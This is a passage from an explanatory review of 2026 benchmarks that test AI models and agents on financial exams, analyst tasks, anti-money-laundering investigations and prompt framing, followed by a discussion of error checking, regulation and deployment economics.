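For R1 on questions with complete information, p was 28% and h was 3.2%. At the same rates, a model that starts at 96% would gain 1.1 points and lose 3.1. To improve overall, it would have to spoil fewer than 1.2% of its right answers. Stronger models may be better at ignoring a useless formula, but they also have more right answers that it could spoil.

The source of the material also matters. In the CFA study by Yao and colleagues, the passages that helped with conceptual questions came from the syllabus those questions tested.

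One way to limit the damage is to use retrieval only when it seems likely to help. Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the public half of their questions to predict when to run the second retrieval method, based on the question and GPT-4o's first attempt. On the 5,088 private questions, the model selected 404 for retrieval. This corrected 55 answers and spoiled 35, which raised the score from 70.83% to 71.23%. The net gain of 20 correct answers is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Some of it may come from giving GPT-4o another attempt after its program failed, rather than from the formulas, because seven of the statistical model's 27 inputs concern whether the first program ran properly and gave a readable answer.

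Asking a model to check its own work helped even less. On 369 of the hardest questions with complete information, a model reviewed the sign, units and size of its result. It changed 47 answers, correcting 11 and making 10 correct ones wrong. Having a model write a plan before solving 300 other questions corrected 42 answers and made 52 correct ones wrong. Reviewing a result can catch an implausible figure, but a model that misunderstands a rule will probably misunderstand it again when it checks.

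### The hardest exam questions

Lin and colleagues also ran 17 models on the whole set without help. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 85.29%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 84.75%. Those scores understate both models' ability, because a quarter of the questions lack information needed to answer them. On the questions with complete information, the two models scored 96.0% and 95.3%.

The missing material also distorts the comparison between exams. On the full set, every model did worse at CFA Level II than at Level III, which the paper takes as a sign that a later exam isn't necessarily harder for models. But Level II depends heavily on case studies and tables. On questions with complete information, 14 of the 17 models did better at Level II than at Level III. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.1% at Level I, 93.9% at Level II and 90.5% at Level III, so its scores fell with each level, as in most of the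 earlier CFA results.

The benchmark labels a question as hard if, on average, no more than a third of the models got it right. Of the 1,437 hard questions, 372 have complete information. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 54.6% of those 372 correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.5%. Blind guessing would score about 30%, and 14 of the 17 models did worse than that. These low scores are largely a result of how the questions were selected, since most of the models had to fail a question for it to count as hard.

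Calculations with numerical options make up 20% of the full set but only 6% of the hard questions with complete information. Questions that require judgement, or a choice between similar statements, make up 44% of the full set and 53% of those hard questions. Among hard questions with missing information, 46% are calculations, which can't be done properly without their tables. Pooling all 1,437 hard questions could easily suggest that models struggle to calculate, when in many cases the numbers were missing. The paper doesn't sort the models' errors by cause, so it can't show how many of the remaining failures are conceptual.

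Among the questions that gave complete information, all 17 models missed the same 47. The models may share a misunderstanding, or the answer keys may be wrong. Reviewers had corrected 36 keys before the test, but the 47 are only 0.6% of these questions, so a very low rate of remaining mistakes would explain them all. Models that missed a hard question also tended to choose the same wrong option, which fits either explanation. Finance experts could settle this by solving the 47 questions without seeing the key.

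FinExam-10K also accidentally tests the effect of missing facts, because some of its questions lack the information needed to answer them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's two scores imply that it got about 54% of these questions right, although guessing would score at most a third. It may have seen some of them during training or found clues in the wording of the options.

### Removing a fact

Dai and colleagues built RealFin, a 2026 benchmark, from 1,178 questions in the style of the CFA exams (in English) and Chinese accountancy exams (in Chinese). Annotators rewrote many of the questions to remove a fact that the answer depends on, such as an economic assumption, a calculation method, a limit set by a contract, or the accounting standard that applies. For example, a question about a machine's yearly depreciation has no single answer if it doesn't specify the depreciation method.

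According to the abstract, performance drops consistently when facts are missing, but most of the published scores go up. All five general-purpose models did better on the English questions with missing facts, averaging about 88%. The paper suggests that a guessed assumption sometimes happens to match the reference answer. A model can then score a point by choosing the option that was right before the annotators removed the fact. Because a high score on these questions may reflect good guessing, and the two sets contain different numbers of questions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing fact.

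In a further version of the test, which is easier to interpret, the team replaced the expected answer with "none of the above", so that every other option was wrong or unsupported. The general-purpose models, which date from 2024 and 2025, still chose one of those other options for 34% of the English questions and 60% of the Chinese ones. One question, about how far a bond's yield will fall, leaves out the information needed to answer it. GPT-5.1-mini first chose 0.25 percentage points, the figure in the original question. When that option was removed, it wrote that it couldn't answer the question and then chose 0.20 percentage points.

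Even these figures probably understate how often the models guess. A model that assumes 25 without saying so will correctly choose "none of the above" even though it guessed, because 25 isn't among the options. An option such as "there isn't enough information" would have distinguished models that guessed from those that recognized that a fact was missing.

The models' explanations point the same way. Dai and colleagues checked whether eight open models named the missing fact when they answered the English questions:

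| Model | Chose "none of the above" | Explanation named the missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 20.7% |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3% | 29.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.6% | 12.3% |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7% | 8.4% |
| Fin-R1 | 84.5% | 42.5% |
| CFGPT2-7B | 75.2% | 8.5% |
| DISC-FinLLM-13B | 12.3% | 2.3% |
| FinGPT-7B | 3.5% | 0.0% |

Fin-R1, which did badly on company accounts, named the missing fact most often. On the Chinese questions, GPT-OSS-120B chose the right option 84.6% of the time but named the missing fact only 1.1% of the time. The models were told to give a reason but not that a fact might be missing, so asking directly what was missing might have produced better explanations. But an adviser has to know which fact is missing to ask for it.

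Some of RealFin's other results look like errors in reporting. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the Chinese questions apparently rose from 10.5% to 84.6% when facts were missing. But in both languages, its scores on questions with missing facts match its scores on questions with "none of the above" to two decimal places, and the same is true of two other models. One set of results probably appears in both places, although the paper suggests that these models treat "none of the above" like any other option.

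Lin and colleagues asked a model directly whether each question could be answered. It flagged 595 of 599 questions with missing information, but it also rejected 320 of 600 complete ones. When the model answered only the questions it had accepted, its accuracy rose from 57.6% to 85.9%, but it answered fewer than one question in four. Some of its rejections of complete questions may be reasonable, since experts in FinForge found many ambiguous questions that a model judge had accepted as complete.

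### Changing the numbers

Scores can also be too high because a model has seen the questions before. Lin and colleagues keep half of their questions private. The 17 models ranked in nearly the same order on both halves, but on questions with complete information, every model scored higher on the public half, by 2.2 points on average. Contamination could explain this gap, but the public questions could also be easier. The private questions also come from existing study materials, so models may have seen some of them too.

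*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Sahnan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions with new numbers, so they can't have memorised the answers. It has 270 question templates covering 54 topics in 12 areas of finance, from corporate finance to cryptocurrencies. A program fills each template with random names and figures and calculates every step of the solution. The main test gave 30 models ten versions of each template, or 2,700 questions. Large models such as GPT-4.1 did well overall but had trouble with the templates that need the most steps. Smaller models did worse, even those trained on financial text.

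Giving a problem new numbers rules out a memorised answer, but not a memorised method. Finance textbooks commonly cover compound interest, and the templates are public, so later models may have learned the exact steps. This may not matter to someone who only wants the right figure, but it does matter for predicting how a model will handle a problem that fits no familiar template.

The benchmark also grades the steps of each solution. A step counts as correct if its wording is similar enough to a step in the reference solution and its result is within 5% of the reference result. The final answer gets the same tolerance. This can detect a correct final answer reached through wrong intermediate figures, which most of the tests in earlier sections would miss.

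But 5% is too generous to catch many conceptual errors. In the loan example from the first section, dividing the yearly payment by 12 puts the answer out by 1.1%, so it would pass. One of the benchmark's own templates has the same weakness. It asks for the compound interest on a sum at a random rate of between 2% and 10%, over a small number of years. Suppose a model uses simple interest instead. Over one year, the two are identical. Over two years at a rate r, compound interest is 2r + r² of the sum invested and simple interest is 2r, so the answer is too low by

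r² / (2r + r²) = r / (2 + r)

Over two years at 10%, the highest rate in the template, simple interest is 4.8% less than compound interest. A model that doesn't compound would therefore pass on the final answer whenever the program drew a term of one or two years. Over three years, it would still pass at any rate below about 5.2%.

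## Analyst work and deployment in financial firms

Analysts rarely start with all the figures they need. They have to find the right documents, decide which adjustments to make, calculate the result and show a colleague how they reached it. *FinProBench* (2026) notes that benchmarks seldom require complete pieces of work, such as research reports and valuation models. Several tests from 2026 come closer to this kind of work by using *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as search and code.

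### Finance Agent

*Finance Agent* (2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI, tests the kind of research that junior analysts at investment banks do. Version 2 has 927 questions about listed companies, and the published scores come from 450 that Vals AI keeps private. An agent gets two hours per question and six tools: a search of American company filings, a web search, a page downloader, a tool for querying the downloaded pages, a calculator and a history of share prices.

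Each question has a list of weighted checks, some of which are "dealbreakers". An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, and any other answer earns partial credit for the checks it passes. Three models grade the answers.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Vals AI's *Finance Agent* leaderboard of 19 November 2026 with 69.47% on the current version, 2.1, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%. The best score on version 2 was 65.40%. Most models tested on both versions scored higher on 2.1 (Claude Opus 5.5, for example, went from 58.6% to 67.9%), so the difference between the top scores doesn't measure progress.

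The scores by type of task come from version 2, and each is the best that any model achieved:

| Type of task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Comparing results with forecasts and company guidance | 84.8% |
| General qualitative analysis | 83.4% |
| General quantitative analysis | 81.8% |
| Share price reactions and returns | 79.7% |
| Changes in what companies disclose | 74.5% |
| Adjusting reported profit | 60.5% |
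| Comparing the valuations of similar companies | 52.0% |
| Prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | 34.5% |

The best scores on general qualitative and quantitative questions differ by less than two points. Scores drop by much more on tasks that require combining several documents, making accounting adjustments or doing a long chain of calculations.

A conceptual error can reverse the answer to one quantitative question, whether Centene, an American health insurer, owed its customers a rebate for 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe a rebate if they spend too little of their premiums on medical care, and for several kinds of plan the minimum is 85%. In 2020 Centene spent $86,264 million of its $100,055 million in premiums on care, or 86.2%, so the company as a whole was above the minimum. An agent that divided by premiums and service revenue together, $103,800 million, would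 get 83.1% and wrongly report a rebate. Even the correct answer needs a qualification, because the minimum legally applies to individual plans, and some of those did owe rebates.

### Why the scores are far below exam scores

Claude Fable 5 scored between 97% and 100% on five of the six Japanese exams in the study by Sugiura and colleagues, but 56.3% on version 2 of Finance Agent. The model knew the same finance in both tests, but an exam supplies the facts, while an agent may have to find them in a footnote. Many Finance Agent questions also depend on unstated industry conventions, and the grading checks can require points that a skilled analyst would add without being asked.

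The grading also lowers the scores because one missed requirement can fail an otherwise good answer, as in Saturn's audit of chatbots. Vals AI separately reports the share of answers that pass every check. For the best model on version 2, it lists this share as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another, so either 49% or 44% of the answers failed at least one check. Version 2 has no score for human analysts, so it isn't clear how many of these answers a bank would have accepted from a junior employee.

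In *BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), 52 finance professionals wrote 928 research tasks and divided each solution into steps worth points, to find out where agents fail. The best of ten agents earned 58.8% of the points, and all ten got fewer than 45% of the final answers right. The professionals chose questions that leading agents found difficult, so agents would probably do better on everyday work.

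One task asks how fast the subscription revenue of Udemy, an online learning company, would grow under certain assumptions. The business had $527.20 million in annual revenue. The agent has to find that large customers renew at a rate of 97%, apply this rate to the whole business and add the $25 million that the question assumes from new customers:

527.20 × 0.97 + 25 = 536.38

That is growth of 1.74%. With a renewal rate of 96%, growth would be 0.74%, so misreading the rate by one percentage point would more than halve the result.

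Agents appeared weakest at the calculation steps, but an agent that starts with the wrong figure usually loses the later points as well. When Wang and colleagues looked only at attempts with every source and definition right, most models scored about the same on calculation. They conclude that many failures happen before the final arithmetic. Some of the remaining calculation failures are probably conceptual. The team sorted the steps by their first verb, so a step that begins "Calculates" can test whether the agent chose the right formula as well as whether it multiplied correctly.

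### When professionals disagree

Some analyst work has no single right answer. A *discounted cash flow model* values a company by forecasting the cash it will generate and discounting this back to today at a rate that reflects the risk. If the company generates C next year and that amount grows at a rate g for ever, its value at a discount rate r is

C / (r − g)

With C at 100 million, g at 2% and r at 8%, the company is worth 1,667 million.

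Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, compared financial models that professional analysts had built independently for the same company. The median difference in the discount rate was 1.47 percentage points. Raising the rate by that much in the example, to 9.47%, would lower the value by 20%, to 1,339 million. When the team marked one analyst's model against another's, the median score was 33%. The analysts' values per share were within 10% of each other in only 24% of comparisons.

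A test that uses one expert's model as the answer key will therefore mark many defensible answers wrong. In their own test, GAUGE, Lu and colleagues use code to check things that have one right answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. For several of the assumptions, they accept a range of values based on 1,001 professional workbooks. The agents had half an hour and no internet access, and 55 people did the same kind of task under the same scoring rules:

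| Who built the model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Senior analysts | 88.3 |
| Junior analysts | 66.0 |
| Claude Fable 5, the best of 24 agents | 53.4 |
| Finance students | 43.2 |

Claude Fable 5 beat three of the 18 junior analysts and none of the 12 senior ones. Every agent scored higher on building the spreadsheet than on financial judgement, typically by 26 points, whereas senior analysts had a gap of 3.6 points. The agents' main weakness was working out assumptions that suited the particular company. The accepted ranges reflect what analysts normally do, so the test can't show whose forecasts would have been most accurate.

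In *Hedge-Bench*, Cho, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked more open-ended questions, such as how a betting company should respond to prediction markets. They recorded pairs of hedge fund analysts discussing a company and turned the analysts' arguments into a marking scheme for 102 tasks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a complete answer in about one attempt in six. It made 67% of the expected points, but only 55% after the model judge removed points that relied on facts missing from the cited documents. The same correction lowered GPT-5.5's figure only from 52% to 50%. Someone choosing between the two might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5, which made fewer of the expected points but invented less. Another pair of analysts might have made different arguments, so a missing point isn't necessarily a mistake.

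### Investigating suspicious payments

Banks use software to flag unusual transactions that may involve money laundering. A first-line investigator then decides whether to close each alert or escalate it to a senior colleague, and records the reasons. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports on L1 AML Bench, a test of this work that Bretton AI released in December 2026. It covers 79 cases and 14 models. To pass, a model has to make the right decision and write an accurate record that the bank could defend.

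Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, 43%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 40% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 37%. Across all 14 models, decisions matched those of human analysts 65% of the time. If half of the cases called for escalation, a coin toss would match the analysts 50% of the time. Only 28% of attempts combined the right decision with an adequate record, so more than half of the correct decisions had an inadequate record.

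For 11 of the models, errors of judgement caused at least 70% of the wrong decisions. A model could recognise the warning signs and still draw the wrong conclusion, as GPT-5 did on the ethics question about the investment model. The average pass rate fell to 13% on complex cases with ten or more counterparties. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they raised unnecessary ones. Missed escalations are more dangerous because a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

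Bretton AI sells AI services for this work to banks, so it has an interest in how people see the problem. The answer key is a set of decisions by human analysts, who may disagree with one another, as the valuation analysts did. Every model failed the same 24 cases, and independent investigators could check whether those cases have a clear answer.

These results count against Yao and colleagues' proposal to use models for compliance monitoring, which they based on the models' ethics scores. An exam question describes the conduct to judge, whereas an investigator has to work out what happened from payment records and then defend the decision. Models may still be useful for collecting the records and drafting the file, but a high ethics score doesn't show that they can decide which alerts to close.

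### How wording changes an assessment

A model can have the right figures and still judge them inconsistently. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) describes an experiment on *framing*, the presentation of the same information in a positive or negative way. The researchers, James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi, sent each of nine OpenAI models 900 prompts covering ten investment situations. EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026) describes one pair of prompts, in which a firm either kept 77% of its clients in a year or lost 23%.

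The assessment changed even though the two statements mean the same thing. The effect was strongest and most consistent for client retention and for drawdowns, which are falls in an investment's value from its peak. Adding an explanation of framing bias to the prompt made little difference. Rewriting the prompt by hand to include both the positive and negative versions reduced the effect most. Using a separate model to detect and rewrite slanted prompts also helped in most tests.

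The people in the experiment rewrote the prompts but didn't review the answers, so it supports a narrower claim than CFA Institute's conclusion that human oversight is the most effective safeguard. A manager who sees only the finished assessment of "23% churn" may have no reason to suspect that the model would have written a better one if the prompt had said "77% retention". The study also used only hypothetical cases and one company's models, so the size of the effect in a real investment firm is unknown.

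*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) reports an experiment in which models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the returns. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good. Testing only the probability estimates would have missed the problem. Auburn University (2026) describes research by Stace Sirmans that found that models show other biases also seen in human investors, including anchoring on irrelevant numbers and reluctance to accept losses.

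### How errors build up in a report

Most benchmarks score one answer at a time, but a client usually receives a document with many figures. If each figure is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a report with n figures contains no errors with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy per figure | 5 figures | 20 figures | 50 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
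| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

For a 95% chance that all 20 figures are right, the model needs to get each one right about 99.7% of the time.

Some current models are close to the first row. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests models on calculating American households' taxes and benefits. GPT-6 Sol, the best of 46 models in September 2026, matched the reference amounts exactly 95.0% of the time. The test covers 18 amounts. If a household needed all 18 and errors were independent, the model would get the full set right 40% of the time.

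In practice, errors are often related. With 20 figures and 95% accuracy, the average number of errors is one per report, whatever the pattern. But the share of reports with no errors can be anywhere from 0% to 95%:

| Pattern of errors | Reports with no errors |
|---|---|
| One report in 20 is wrong throughout, the rest are right | 95% |
| Errors are independent | 36% |
| Every report has exactly one wrong figure | 0% |

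Errors cluster when many figures depend on one input. For example, a wrong sales forecast distorts the estimates of profit, tax, cash flow and the company's value. Mantle's *Assets & Wealth Extraction Benchmark* counts a similar mistake, in which a model reads a table in thousands as if it were in single units. Every amount taken from the table is then wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the ratio between any two of them is still correct.

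The opposite pattern occurs when a model always makes the same mistake on one kind of calculation, as Qwen3-235B may have done with inventory days. If a firm's standard report included that ratio, almost every report would contain an error, even if the other figures were right.

How errors are distributed across reports affects how well spot checks work. Checking any one figure exposes a report that is wrong throughout, but checking five figures at random finds a single error among 20 only 25% of the time. A firm should therefore measure how often complete reports are right, as well as the accuracy of single figures, and look for calculations that fail every time.

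### Which checks catch which errors

A general instruction to "check the output" doesn't tell a reviewer what to look for. Different causes of error need different checks:

| What went wrong | What can catch it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Run the calculation as code and recompute the totals separately | A wrong formula |
| Wrong line, period or unit | Link every input to its place in the source document | A correct figure used for the wrong purpose |
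| Outdated rule | Look up the rule in a current official source | A current rule applied to the wrong case |
| Wrong method or assumption | Have an expert approve both before the calculation | Slips made afterwards |
| Missing fact | List the necessary facts and ask for any that are absent | A fact that nobody thought to list |
| Slanted wording | Run both versions and compare the assessments | A bias that affects both versions equally |

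A high average score can hide a serious fault. One workbook in GAUGE passed 96% of the checks, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years, which makes the whole workbook unusable. Lu and colleagues therefore cap the score when a workbook fails one of eight basic tests. A firm could similarly reject any workbook that doesn't balance. Ordinary software can run this check on every draft, so experts don't need to.

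Experts add more value by reviewing assumptions, where GAUGE found the agents weakest, than by recalculating the spreadsheet. If the discount rate is unsuitable, recalculating will give the same wrong value. Experts can review the assumptions before the agent builds anything.

A second model can also review the work, but it may miss the same errors as the first. On the 30% of money laundering cases that every model failed, its review might only add false confidence.

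A model's ability to ask for missing facts needs its own test, because in RealFin, GPT-OSS-120B often chose the right option without naming the missing fact. A test of an adviser's system should therefore require it to write the question it would ask the client. Firms could build such tests with the method in *FinAutoRubric* (2026), in which experts write reusable guidance once, and agents and code turn it into a marking scheme for each new question. A firm can then apply its own standards without writing every test by hand, but its experts still need to check the schemes for the kind of ambiguity that affected FinForge.

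### What firms report about actual use

Investment professionals already use models to summarise filings, extract key figures, compare similar companies and suggest preliminary recommendations, according to the CFA Institute. A reader can check an extracted figure against the filing, but a list of suggested investments doesn't show which companies the model overlooked. If the model tends to favour large, well-known companies, a portfolio could gradually fill up with their shares without anyone having chosen that.

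Nearly all banks in a survey by the research company Chartis use some form of AI against financial crime. One in three has fully deployed it to prevent fraud, and more than 20% have done so to monitor transactions for money laundering. Traditional machine learning and language processing are the most common types, so these figures are little evidence that banks trust agents like those in L1 AML Bench.

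Much of the public detail about such agents comes from the companies that sell them. One of Bretton AI's customers, a financial technology company that moves money, cut escalations from first-line to enhanced review by about 95%. This saves senior analysts' time but doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose the first line used to escalate 100 alerts a month, 10 of which needed it. After a 95% cut, it escalates only five, so senior analysts miss at least five of the 10 serious cases. The cut is safe only if at least 95% of the earlier escalations were unnecessary. That may be true, since monitoring systems produce many false alarms, but checking would require reviewing a sample of closed alerts.

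Bretton AI organises its own services in a way that is consistent with its benchmark results. At the payments company Meso, Bretton AI closes clear false positives and passes decisions about risk to people. When it launched a product for complex cases, Bretton AI (2026) described an experienced investigator's judgement as the most valuable asset in such work. Bretton AI's *AI-native managed services for AML* describes a managed service that also employs teams of about ten human analysts to work on clients' alerts.

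### What regulators require

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 framework as the main US guidance on testing banks' models. Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

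The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It covers other kinds of AI, such as the traditional machine learning that leads in the Chartis survey. The guidance therefore covers how a large bank should test a statistical model that flags payments, but not how it should test a language model that investigates them. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

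The guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and supervisors won't criticize banks for not following it, according to the FDIC statement in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported in July that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on generative AI and agents. Banks still have duties under other laws. For example, a bank that fails to report suspicious activity can't excuse itself by saying that an agent closed the alert.

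The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for them. It excludes systems that detect financial fraud from this category, and an agent that helps an analyst value a company would normally fall outside it too. In Britain, the FCA said in 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, whether a person or a model prepares the advice.

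According to EconoTimes, a February 2025 amendment in India explicitly makes financial intermediaries responsible for the AI results they act on, including results from tools they buy from other companies. This matters for firms using a general-purpose model, because they can't inspect its training and have to rely on testing its output.

### When an agent saves work

The case for wider use is strongest for tasks whose sources a reviewer can check quickly. The best agents score above 80% on several kinds of analysis in Finance Agent, and they are cheap. Claude Fable 5.2 takes three and a half minutes and costs $4.83 per task. Inkling 2 Small scores 67.5%, two points lower, and costs 18 cents. Mannix (2026) reports in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* that recent progress in maths makes it plausible for agents to help with quantitative research too. Using different models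 for different tasks could improve results further. Wang and colleagues found that a simple program that chose a model by the type of task and source earned 7.6% more points than the best single model.

*Now AI Can Pass Mock Exams* (Kanokogi, 2026) argues that agents can process information quickly but may miss inconsistent assumptions and management claims that experienced analysts would question. In this view, analysts will spend less time producing work and more time deciding what to question. Senior analysts far outperformed every agent on judgement in GAUGE, which supports this view. But junior analysts currently learn that judgement partly by building financial models, so a firm that gives all of this work to agents may later have fewer people able to review it.

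Whether an agent saves time depends on how long the review takes. Suppose a person needs T hours to do a task, an agent produces a fully correct draft with probability a, and checking a draft takes c hours. If the person has to start again whenever the draft is wrong, the expected time with the agent is

c + (1 − a)T

If analysts have to rebuild failed drafts from scratch, an agent saves time on average only when checking a draft takes less than the time to build the model by hand multiplied by the share of drafts that are fully correct. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that an expert needs 8 to 10 hours to build a discounted cash flow model. The best score on modelling tasks in version 2 of the Finance Agent benchmark was 34.5%, and because that score includes partial credit, the share of fully correct answers can't be higher. Even if 34.5% of drafts were fully correct, checking a model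 that takes nine hours to build would have to take less than about three hours. The agent would save more time if analysts could reuse the sound parts of failed drafts.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer finds every error. If the reviewer misses some, the firm has to weigh the time saved against the harm those errors cause. The harm may be small when an analyst misses a rounding error in an internal note, but large when an investigator closes an alert about a real money launderer.
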